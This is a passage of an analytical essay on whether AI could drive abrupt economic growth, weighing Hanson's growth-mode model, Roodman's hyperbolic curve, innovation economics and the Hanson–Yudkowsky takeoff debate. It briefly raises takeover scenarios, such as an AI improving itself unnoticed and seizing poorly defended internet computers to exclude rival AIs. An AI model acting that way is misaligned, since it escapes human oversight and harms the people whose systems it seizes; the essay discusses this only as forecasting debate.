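Gradual growth could still owe a great deal to one invention. The railway was the usual candidate for nineteenth-century America until the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure its contribution in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Fogel estimated what it would have cost to move the goods that railways carried in 1890 between the same places by river, canal and wagon. He included the indirect costs of slower transport, such as the extra stocks that merchants would have had to hold while the canals were frozen. He called the difference between this total and the actual cost the "social saving".

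For farm products shipped between regions, the saving came to about 0.6% of national output. Fogel later extended the calculation to all freight and got a little under 5%. An economy that is 5% poorer and grows by 2% a year per person catches up in about two and a half years. That gain would be far too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure even if the whole network had appeared overnight, and Americans took about sixty years to build it.

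Fogel's number is small because he credited the railway only with its advantage over the next best alternative. Without railways, Americans would have dug more canals and improved their roads. He planned some 5,000 miles of extra canals to show that canals could have reached most of the farmland. It is easy to overstate an invention's effect by crediting it with everything people use it for.

Fogel's method exaggerates the saving in one respect, because it assumes that shippers would have sent the same goods over the same routes even when the price would have led them to buy locally. But it also leaves out much of what cheap transport made possible, such as large factories that sell to a national market. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later included some of these effects and found much larger gains for the whole economy. Even if America without railways would have been a quarter poorer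 in 1890, railways would have added about half a percentage point a year to growth over sixty years, which is a lot for one invention but not a jump.

### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can be steady within an era and still jump between eras, as Hanson expects. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) assembles 54 estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time, the output figures are guesses about population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. The paper describes the series as a few growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, so its growth hardly shows in the total at first.

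| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

To combine an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*, Hanson used the formula

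output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

where *a* sets how sharply one takes over from the other. If *a* is 1, the two simply add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it was about 0.09, which Hanson reads as a sign that industry and farming mostly helped each other.

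Hanson based his forecast on the three ratios in the last column of the table. He assumed that the next mode would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. He thought the change would probably come within a century.

This is compatible with the slow English figures because Hanson measures abruptness against the doubling time of the era that is ending. In a later article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that the switch to industry took a few centuries, which is quick for an economy that had been doubling every 900 years. He argued in Cato Unbound's *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* that an equally abrupt switch would take less than 15 years in an economy that doubles every 15 years.

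The IEEE Spectrum article also describes how the switch might go if it were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. Output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and it might grow a millionfold over the following two years. This would probably be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, since three years of unusual growth leave little room for an earlier four-year doubling.

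Hanson expects this abrupt change but, as in the debate with Yudkowsky, denies that one project would control it. He suggests that the cause could be a machine that can do most human mental work and is cheap to copy. He imagines billions of these machines working throughout the economy, with most of the income going to the many people who own real estate or businesses that build, maintain and supply them. In the same article, he says it is unlikely that a single machine will improve itself unnoticed for a week and then take over the world any time soon.

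### Problems with the two-week forecast

The version of the model that Hanson prefers has since predicted growth poorly. The industrial mode was supposed to overtake the older one in 2020. When two modes are equal, the formula gives total growth as the average of their rates, here between 5% and 6% a year. The world economy has been growing at closer to 3%. It has never approached the 6.3-year doubling time from which Hanson calculated the two weeks. He had explained that gap by saying that the transition to industry was still under way.

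Hanson also fitted a simpler version, which adds up four exponentials and has industry doubling every 15 years. It needs an extra mode, starting around 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. If this mode is real, the recent speed-ups were only about 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. Using only data up to 1900, the simpler version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version, which produced his two-week figure, was less accurate, predicting 22-fold growth.

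His later figures vary too. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he divides a 15-year doubling time by a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times and gets a new doubling time of a week to a month. The correct result is three weeks to three months. In a more recent restatement, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, the economy doubles "every few months or faster" after a transition of roughly a decade. Any of these rates would transform the world, but the forecast is much less precise than a figure in weeks suggests.

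### One accelerating curve

Other economists see the same history as a single process that keeps speeding up, rather than a series of separate modes. Michael Kremer gave the best-known version in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. Ideas raise output, and for most of history more output led to more people, who then had more ideas. Population should therefore grow faster as it gets larger, and Kremer found this pattern in population estimates going back a million years.

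Kremer also had some independent evidence. Rising seas cut off several regions from one another at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the theory's prediction, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in other ways, such as the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

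In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) works out a more careful version of the curve. He illustrates the mechanism with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which raises every input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36. Output grows by a larger multiple each generation, and the acceleration comes from technology. If technology stood still, or grew at a fixed rate whatever the economy did, growth could not keep accelerating like this.

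Roodman's equation for the long run is

growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B*

plus a term for depreciation and a random shock at every moment. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential, and if *B* is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. From estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman found a *B* of about 0.55. Leaving aside the other two terms, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by nearly half, and the next doubling takes about a third less time. The median date for infinity is 2047.

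Roodman reads the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and might explode, collapse or do some of both. He does not take it literally, just as von Foerster did not believe in infinite population. The model's random shocks also change the timing a good deal. When he ran it twenty times from the same starting point in 10,000 BC, one simulated history exploded by 3000 BC, while others had still not done so by AD 5000.

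Roodman also checked whether the Industrial Revolution was a normal stretch of this curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and generated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and output was above the 90th percentile both times. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This is strong evidence that the growth rate really changed, because Roodman was trying to fit a single curve. The four data points since 1990 were all unusually low, so recent growth has been slower than the curve implies.

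Economic growth accelerated over a long period, then held steady in America for 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both patterns with the same fall in birth rates that made von Foerster's formula fail. Once richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra researchers, and growth became steady. Whether AI could restart the acceleration by doing the research itself is a question for models of automated research.

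### How little the early data can show

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the long acceleration happened. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he reviewed several sets of estimates and found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a continuous curve.

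Estimates of early growth rates are very sensitive to errors in the population figures. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population history much of this literature relies on, estimated 170 million people in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies a doubling about every 1,100 years. If the true population in AD 1 was 50% larger, the doubling time becomes about 2,000 years. Christiano, who replied to Garfinkel at length, accepted that errors of this size are quite possible and that the figures for those centuries are therefore weak evidence of whether growth was speeding up.

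He still preferred the single curve. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better, and a model with three separate modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better whether or not it is true. He also suspected that people take the modes seriously mainly because they already think of farming and industry as revolutions. The objection about adjustable numbers applies to Hanson's paper. The average error there is about 2% for the growth modes and 10% for the best hyperbola, but the growth modes have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three.

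Roodman pointed out in a comment on the post that Garfinkel had mostly tested a narrow version of the theory, in which growth rises in exact proportion to output. Any *B* above zero would eventually give the same acceleration. He also conceded that growth may well speed up in episodes, and that these episodes may all be over. *A note on historical economic growth* reaches a similar position, describing the accelerating curve as a reasonable but ambiguous fit. The data show that growth sped up greatly around the Industrial Revolution, but they are probably not good enough to show the shape of growth before then.

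### What two or three transitions can support

Hanson's inference depends on past jumps resembling one another closely enough to predict the next. He concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor", and in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that changes in growth rates have had only a handful of causes. Only two of the transitions in his table, to farming and to industry, are changes from one kind of economy to another. He gets a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier growth mode, though he admits that it is not directly comparable.

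If we accept the table anyway and treat the three speed-ups as random draws from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting one more draw gives a 90% range for the next doubling time of about five days to a month. If we leave out the speed-up that describes brains and use only the two economic ones, the range is less than a day to about six months. The forecast looks precise mainly because the three numbers happened to fall close together.

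Even under the wider range, growth would be far from ordinary, since an economy that doubles every six months would be unlike anything in history. But the range applies only if another transition is coming. Garfinkel's one-off change gives no reason to expect one, and growth has lately slowed. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* observes that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3.5% three doublings later, a slowdown that seems to have no precedent over so many doublings.

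The estimated chance of another transition depends heavily on whether one counts years or doublings of output. Two transitions in roughly 10,000 years imply about a 2% chance of one in any given century. Hanson counts doublings. Hunting and farming each lasted seven to nine doublings, and industry had already had about ten by 2008, so by this measure a new mode would be overdue. Counting doublings makes sense if, as Hanson supposes, new modes become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. Years are the better measure if new modes depend on rare accidents, and two transitions are too few to tell which is right.

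## Why economists expect progress to come from many producers

The history of growth rates doesn't show whether one team could speed up growth alone, because thousands of firms together could also do it. Economists argue against a lone team on the grounds that a useful technology needs a few large insights and thousands of small ones, and most of the small ones come from specialists and users who trade with one another. Knowledge also leaks, so a firm can rarely keep its discoveries to itself for long. A team that closes itself off therefore loses more by missing other people's improvements than it gains by hiding its own.

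The last step compares two quantities, and it can fail even if the other steps are sound. A team that makes most of the discoveries in its field loses little by ignoring everyone else.

### What Engelbart's team lacked

Hanson thinks Engelbart's team had the large insights but lacked the small ones. He doubts the team would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled in time to see modern tools demonstrated. Someone who has seen a modern word processor still has to work out what happens when two people edit the same line, or which commands confuse beginners. Many such problems appear only after a lot of people have used the product.

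Any team can lose its funding, so the loss proves little by itself. Hanson puts more weight on how the team performed while it had money. He observed that the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, which is where a strong loop should have shown first (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Most people eventually got the mouse and hypertext from other organisations.

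Yudkowsky instead thought the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. In his view, human brains had a lot of it and took over the world. He thought Engelbart's team had too little for its plan to work, even with more small insights, because a better mouse doesn't make an engineer much cleverer. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

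Engelbart's case isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Grace's survey is better evidence that small steps matter, but it doesn't show who took them.

### What specialists gain from one another

Hanson's argument about where progress comes from goes back to an essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999). Autarky means economic self-sufficiency, and Hanson thinks futurists expect more of it than is likely. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. Towns then began to specialise and trade, first across regions and later across the world. Goods now travel very long distances, but the benefits of specialising far outweigh the cost of transport.

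Some of those benefits are lower costs, but a large market also makes it worth searching for improvements. Suppose finding a way to save a dollar per unit costs $50,000. A factory that sells a million units a year would earn that back within weeks, while a workshop that sells a thousand would need 50 years. Hanson gives the example of computer chips. Each generation is harder to design than the last, but a richer world can spend more on designing it. Progress in chips therefore depends partly on growth in farming, shipping and the other industries that buy them.

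According to Hanson, anyone who predicts a local takeoff has to assume that progress in some area of technology depends only on advances within that area, that a small group can keep producing those advances at will, and that great progress there would be enough to take over the world. He wrote that no technology had yet met these conditions. For instance, machines that build things atom by atom might make factory equipment almost free, but spending on such equipment was only about 5% of output, and the rest of manufacturing cost another 10%.

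The essay says that among isolated regions, smaller ones grew more slowly, but it gives no figures. Kremer's comparison of lands cut off by rising seas, including Tasmania, supports the claim, but those regions were isolated for roughly ten thousand years. A company that isolates itself for three years starts with everything published before then and misses only three years of outside improvements. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence about a short period of secret work like the one in the UberTool scenario.

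One of the essay's guesses looks poor today. Hanson suggested that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass for human in conversation. Single language models can now do this and many other tasks. These models are more self-sufficient than he expected, but their makers still buy chips and electricity from other companies.

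### Secrets that other people can rediscover

A firm can lose a secret when someone copies it or works it out independently. Guards and contracts help prevent copying but not independent discovery, so how well secrecy works depends partly on how often others make the same discovery.

Several people have often made the same invention independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such inventions. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly (2010). Five men had a claim to the steamboat and six to the electric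 railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy points out that these lists show that independent discovery is possible but not how common it is. A list of 148 would be impressive if the sociologists had started from 300 inventions, but trivial if they had started from 100,000. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas already known to be big and less common for the rest. Some of that difference may arise because historians look harder for rival claims to famous inventions.

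This is a problem for the economist's argument, which relies on small insights. If rivals seldom rediscover a small improvement, a secretive firm may keep thousands of them to itself for years. But the firm also can't expect to rediscover the small improvements it misses by closing itself off. Whether the firm or its rivals lose more depends mainly on which of them makes more small improvements.

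Merton also mentions scientists who unknowingly repeat a discovery made years earlier, which shows that knowledge does not always reach the people who need it. His explanation also suggests a limit to rediscovery. Rivals can match a team's discovery because they start from the same knowledge and tools. If the team keeps building on its own unpublished results, its rivals will eventually lack the prerequisites for its latest work and have to rediscover the whole chain of results.

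Simultaneous invention also doesn't guarantee that control stays spread out. Bell and Gray reached the patent office on the same day, but Bell's company won the rights to the telephone in 1879, after a legal fight that cost millions of dollars.

### How little of the value innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American firms outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the benefit from the innovations they introduced since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices.

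Nordhaus based this figure on innovators receiving about 7% of the benefit at first and their extra profits then shrinking by about 20% a year as patents expire, rivals imitate them and better products appear. Their share of the yearly benefit falls to between 2% and 3% after five years and below 1% after ten, while everyone else continues to benefit. Nordhaus (2005) again found that the innovators' share was tiny in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, a revised version with estimates for major industries.

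He used the estimate to examine the internet boom. If technology companies could have kept 90% of the benefits of their innovations, faster progress after 1995 would have justified adding about $6 trillion to their value, close to the actual rise in their share prices. His own estimates justified adding only $400 billion. Investors seem to have valued the companies by the total benefits of their technology instead of the share the companies could keep. It would be easy to make the same mistake with UberTool.

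The 2.2% is an average over very different industries. Weather forecasters keep almost none of the value they create, because their knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents can keep a good deal of it. The figure also measures money, not the spread of knowledge. A firm with a secret process may face enough competition that it has to sell cheaply, so its customers get most of the benefit even though its rivals learn nothing. UberTool would not sell its main improvements until the end.

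The 20% figure is more useful for judging how long a lead lasts. At that rate, an innovator loses half of its initial advantage in a little over three years, though this too is an average and doesn't directly measure technical leads.

### What makes the best competitor much better than the rest

Hanson's post "Friendliness Factors" lists fifteen conditions that widen or narrow the best competitor's lead when firms compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. Four of them matter most here.

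A large gap between firms is more likely when design is lumpy, meaning that quality depends on a few big choices. Suppose each design choice has an even chance of being right. If quality depends entirely on one choice, about half the firms succeed completely and the rest fail. If it depends equally on a hundred independent choices, the average firm gets 50 right and the best of twenty firms typically gets about 59, a lead of less than a fifth. A new drug is closer to the first case, because it may depend on finding one molecule that works, and a car is closer to the second.

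Information leaks narrow the gap between the leader and its competitors, because they copy whoever is ahead. How much leaks depends on what a firm has to reveal to do business. A phone maker can buy a rival's phone and take it apart, but a chemical company that sells only a finished compound can hide its process more easily.

A leading firm's advantage also narrows when it depends on other firms. An airline that wants to burn less fuel needs better engines, and the company that makes them will sell the same engines to other airlines. Part of the leader's gain goes to its suppliers, who can pass the improvement on to its competitors.

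Cumulative advantage works in the other direction, since earlier wins make later ones easier. A search engine with many users can learn from their clicks to improve its results, which attracts more users. Hanson's other eleven conditions have similar effects, though some work both ways.

| Condition | Effect on the leader's advantage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Larger | One laboratory has ten times the budget of another |
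| Something cheap to seize and defend | Larger for whoever is first | A claim to a rich ore deposit |
| Many competitors | Smaller over the runner-up, larger over the average | The winner of a race with a thousand runners |
| Long or costly effort before anyone is judged | Larger | A ten-year aircraft programme |
| Shared standards | Smaller | Phones that use the same parts |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Larger | A ban on exporting a key component |
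| Antitrust action | Smaller | A court that breaks up a monopoly |
| Deals to share gains | Firms tolerate a larger gap but share more information | Rivals that own shares in each other |
| Many niches | Smaller, since several firms can survive | Restaurants in different towns |
| Buyers who care greatly about quality | Larger rewards for a small lead | Patients choosing a surgeon |
| Network effects | Success depends less on quality | A messaging service that everyone's friends already use |

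The list cannot be used to make a forecast, because Hanson does not say how much each condition matters and a real industry has conditions of both kinds. He did use it to explain some history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas the arrival of farming and of industry left much less unequal results. Hanson thinks the difference arose mainly because information leaked more easily in the later cases, helped by shared standards, and he sees this as a good sign. His explanation is reasonable, but he fitted it to a handful of events after the fact.

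Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added that competitors with very different designs will vary more, and that some resources are exclusive. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them. He and Hanson largely agreed on the economics of competition but disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

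### Mushrooms and yeast

Some evidence from economists seems to count against the idea of progress from many producers. In his 1998 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Arnold Harberger contrasted productivity growth that works like yeast, which makes a loaf rise evenly, with growth that works like mushrooms, which pop up in places that are hard to predict. In Levy's *Interview with Arnold Harberger* (1999), he said the data look like mushrooms. Productivity gains are extremely uneven across industries, and in almost every data set some industries or firms get less productive while others improve.

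Harberger thinks the winners partly cause the losses. A firm finds a way to cut its costs, lowers its prices and takes customers from its competitors. Suppose one competitor has a factory with fixed costs of $1 million a year that makes 100,000 units a year, or $10 per unit. If its sales halve, the fixed cost rises to $20 per unit. The competitor's measured productivity falls although its know-how is unchanged. The losers may later copy the winner or close, and customers gain in both cases.

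McKinsey Global Institute's *The power of one* found an even more uneven pattern among 8,300 large firms in four sectors in the United States, Britain and Germany from 2011 to 2019. Fewer than a hundred "Standout" firms accounted for about two-thirds of the positive productivity gains. In the American sample, 44 firms with 23% of the employees produced 78% of the gains. Productivity in the American computing subsector grew by 8%. Five firms contributed 8.1 percentage points, so all the others together slightly reduced it.

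In the study, the leaders pulled further ahead in five of the nine subsectors that grew quickly. This also conflicts with the simple view that knowledge spreads and laggards catch up.

Some of this concentration comes from the definition. A firm is a Standout if it adds at least 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in its country's sample. Roughly, a firm with 1% of the workforce can do this by raising its productivity 1%, while a firm with 0.01% of the workforce would have to double its productivity. Standouts are generally neither the most productive firms nor the fastest improvers, and small firms that grew very rapidly contributed the least of the four types in the study. Most of the large contributors were big companies that became somewhat more productive, which is very different from a small, unknown team making a sudden leap.

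Even in the American sample, the average Standout supplied less than 2% of the positive gains. The Standouts included Apple, Amazon, Home Depot and United Airlines, and one firm's success did not prevent the others from succeeding. In a limited follow-up sample, about a third of the Standouts had lost that status by 2019–23, and other firms had joined the group, including some that had previously dragged productivity down. Conversable Economist's *How a small share of firms drive economic growth* (2025) accepts that growth in the short and medium run comes mostly from a small share of firms, but adds that over longer periods the leading firms change and gradual gains elsewhere matter more.

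This kind of concentration differs from dominance because the leading firms change. If forty firms lead and a third of them drop out every few years, most of the growth at any moment comes from a few firms, but no firm captures all of it. To dominate, one firm would have to keep turning each period's gain into a larger gain in the next. Two-thirds of the Standouts kept their status, so leadership is fairly durable, but the study does not show any one of them steadily increasing its lead over the rest.

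Uneven gains can also have a common source. *Yeast vs. Mushrooms*, a reply to Harberger, shows that knowledge spilling over from a single sector could produce all productivity growth and still leave the gains concentrated, because some industries absorb new knowledge better than others. If a general advance in computing raised productivity by 10% in two of ten equal-sized industries and by 1% in the other eight, the two would account for about 71% of the gain, though all ten had access to the same advance. We therefore can't tell where an idea came from by looking at where productivity rose.

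Progress can also be concentrated in a few technologies. The economic historian Crafts, who took up Harberger's question for an earlier period, cites Robert Gordon's description of American productivity growth from 1891 to 1972 as one big wave that rested on a few clusters of technology. But a technology such as electricity can matter more than a hundred other inventions without any one company controlling it.

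### Whether growth depends on a few big cities

Invention is concentrated in certain places as well as certain firms. In 2010 the 27 largest American metropolitan areas had 47% of the population and 65% of the patents. In *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?*, Turner and Weil (2025) take an approach much like Fogel's to the railways. They ask how much poorer the country would have been in 2010 if no city had exceeded a million people since 1900. They imagine each large city as several smaller ones with equally able residents.

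One calculation uses earlier estimates of how city size affects productivity. In its preferred estimates, people in a city ten times larger are about 10% more productive, and inventors there produce about 15% more patents each. On these estimates, if cities had been capped at a million people, output in 2010 would have been 8% lower, and output per person would have grown by an average of 1.58% a year since 1900 instead of 1.66%. With the highest plausible estimates, output would have been 22% lower and growth would have been 1.43% a year.

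The loss is small partly because slower research leaves easier discoveries for later. Inventors would have produced about 7% fewer patents in the 2000s, but the level of technology would have been only 2% lower. Without this effect, the total loss of output would have been about 13% instead of 8%.

Turner and Weil say they may have missed some benefits of cities. For example, the number of good places to build one may be limited. But their result suggests that growth does not depend on a few places, even if those places produce most of the patents. It also makes Hanson seem too confident when he says that specialists who work near one another are "far better" at improving their specialty. In the patent estimate, inventors with more people in their field nearby have a real but modest advantage over those with fewer.

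The calculation assumes that new technology still spreads throughout the country, so it measures the value of being close together, not what a group would lose if it stopped receiving any outside ideas.

### Secrecy without isolation

A firm may be able to learn from others while keeping its own technology private. When Hanson reposted his essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2008, a reader objected that the companies to worry about were not isolated ones but those like Google, which learn from the rest of the world and keep much of what they build to themselves. The reader thought such companies would lose only the money they could have made by selling their private technology sooner.

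Suppose a field produces 100 equally useful improvements a year. A fully closed team, which neither shares its work nor takes in anyone else's, gains only its own improvements, while everyone else gains the rest. A team that takes in everything but publishes nothing gains all 100. If outsiders learn each of this second team's secrets after three years, its lead stops growing once it equals three years of the team's own work. Three years is close to the time Nordhaus estimates it takes for half of an innovator's advantage to disappear.

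| Team's share of the improvements | Yearly gains if fully closed, team against outsiders | Largest lead if it takes in everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 against 95 | About 8 weeks of the field's progress |
| 20% | 20 against 80 | About 7 months |
| 50% | 50 against 50 | 18 months |

A closed team that makes 5% of its field's improvements would have to become 19 times as productive to keep pace with everyone else. This is the economist's objection to UberTool, and it is strong. A secretive team that reads everyone else's work never falls behind, so the objection applies only to how far ahead it can get. The table somewhat overstates how well that team would do, because outsiders who never use its tools won't find their faults or make parts that fit them. Both results depend mostly on the team's share of the field's improvements, and an AI that could do the work of thousands of researchers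 might raise that share very quickly.

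## The case that one project could break away

The idea that an AI might take over its own improvement is much older than the UberTool post. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get itself a bigger, faster or better-designed mind. The returns depend on how much extra thinking it gains and whether it can keep reinvesting that gain.

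Even a high return would not be enough for one project to leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky's argument, which is spread over the 2008 essays and the 2013 report, has roughly four premises:

1. A few insights into the design of minds can matter more than a great mass of detail.
2. A mind that improves its own design feeds its gains back faster than any toolmaker can.
3. The gains can stay inside the project.
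4. A sufficiently capable project needs little from the outside economy.

The first two mainly concern pace and the last two concentration.

### A few insights or many tools

Hanson doubts that minds have a few big secrets. In the conversation that AI Impacts published, he said that most of the value in any toolkit, whether it belongs to a company, a profession or a country, lies in its many specialised tools, and he expects intelligence to be similar. Whoever improves one important part of a mind gets a large advantage if there are only ten such parts, but hardly any if there are 100,000.

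Hanson suspects that academics prefer the second picture because they admire simple theories and think of intelligence as whatever made John von Neumann a great mathematician. That may explain the belief, but it isn't evidence about minds. His better evidence is that firms and living things mostly compete through many small advantages. He grants that researchers might have found only small improvements so far because they haven't yet reached the big ones. He would change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

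### How humans overtook the other apes

Yudkowsky thinks the rise of humans is the kind of example Hanson is asking for. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, and natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in that time. Yudkowsky inferred from this that a small change to an ape's mind can open up a huge range of abilities at once, though Christiano disagreed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals were later good enough for nuclear physics. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase changed the world.

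Yudkowsky also argues that each step up in intelligence was not far harder for evolution than the last. If it had been, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken much longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". His *New report*, an outline of the 2013 work, notes one complication: selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period.

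Hanson attributes the same history to culture. As he understands the research, a person who grew up without any culture would not do much better than a chimpanzee. Our ancestors became somewhat better at watching and copying one another and at controlling their hands and voices. These modest changes took humans past a threshold, after which discoveries could accumulate over generations. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) concludes that the comparison with AI is misleading, because a species can go from having no cumulative technology to having some only once.

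If culture explains most of the gap between humans and other animals, Yudkowsky's comparison is much weaker, because an AI that learns from human writing already has the benefit of human culture and can't gain it a second time. It might still accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, since one AI can copy another's skills without years of teaching. Researchers on animal minds also disagree about how large the gap is. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) describe a consensus that animals' problem-solving abilities form a continuum with ours, but they also note that many scholars see a difference in kind, especially in language and in understanding other minds.

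Christiano instead objects that evolution did not select chimpanzees for inventing things, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. The Astral Codex Ten post compares this to a company with excellent products that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales shoot up once it does, but few companies forget for long. AI developers want useful systems, so Christiano expects them to make easy improvements as soon as they can.

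Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that some small changes to a mind bring very large gains, whatever process finds them. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* extends this to AI, arguing that if simple changes made apes much better at accumulating culture, simple changes may also greatly improve neural networks. But for this to cause a sudden takeoff, researchers would have to miss such a change until their systems were already quite powerful. If they found it early, it would only make a weak system somewhat less weak. Thousands of people are now looking for such changes, whereas nobody was looking for them when apes evolved.

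The human case is also better evidence that progress can be sudden than that it can come from one isolated group. Humans overtook the other apes as many groups that competed with and learned from one another, not as a single tribe.

### Feedback from redesigning a mind

Farming, science and computers gave people food, knowledge and calculating power, but nobody has ever been able to use these to enlarge a human brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic methods. Yudkowsky expects an AI to make the same three kinds of change to itself, and therefore to improve much faster than human institutions ever have.

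He uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, to show how much can depend on the strength of a feedback loop. In a reactor, that strength is *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is 0.99, one neutron leads to about 100 in all before the chain dies out, and if *k* is 0.999, to about 1,000. Above 1, the total keeps growing. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. The growth was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

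Yudkowsky uses the reactor to illustrate why small differences in returns could determine whether an AI's self-improvement fizzles out, proceeds at about the pace of economic growth, or explodes. He says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. He thinks nobody understands minds well enough to do for AI the calculation that Fermi did for uranium.

Christiano replied that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky agreed but thought the mediocre stage might last only a month, or even an hour. He pointed to the difference between a *k* of 0.999 and 1.001 in a nuclear chain reaction. The Astral Codex Ten post makes a good objection to this comparison. Neutrons disappear, but an AI keeps its improvements, so any AI that goes on finding them will eventually get far. How soon it does depends on how long each improvement takes to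 find, and that time could grow as the easy discoveries run out or shrink as the AI gets smarter.

The post also argues that AI probably won't jump from contributing almost nothing to doing all the research. In many laboratories, interns do much of the work but need a brilliant professor for some problems. If AIs pass through a similar stage, they will speed up research considerably before they can do it without people. The length of that stage depends on how quickly AI improves, which the formal models of automated research address.

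### Extending a trend when its cause changes

Hanson's forecasts rely on what he calls the outside view, predicting from how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, defended a cautious version of the alternative, reasoning from the causes at work in the particular case. He thought knowledge of causes could sometimes show that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

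Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months, a trend produced by human engineers. Suppose engineers of at least human ability could think a million times faster. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In about 21 hours, they would have as much thinking time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. If the old trend continued, computers would be only a hundred times faster after ten years, or ten million years of thinking for each engineer. Yudkowsky found this absurd. He was willing to extend the trend to 2015, while humans were still doing the engineering, but not past the point when these faster engineers took over.

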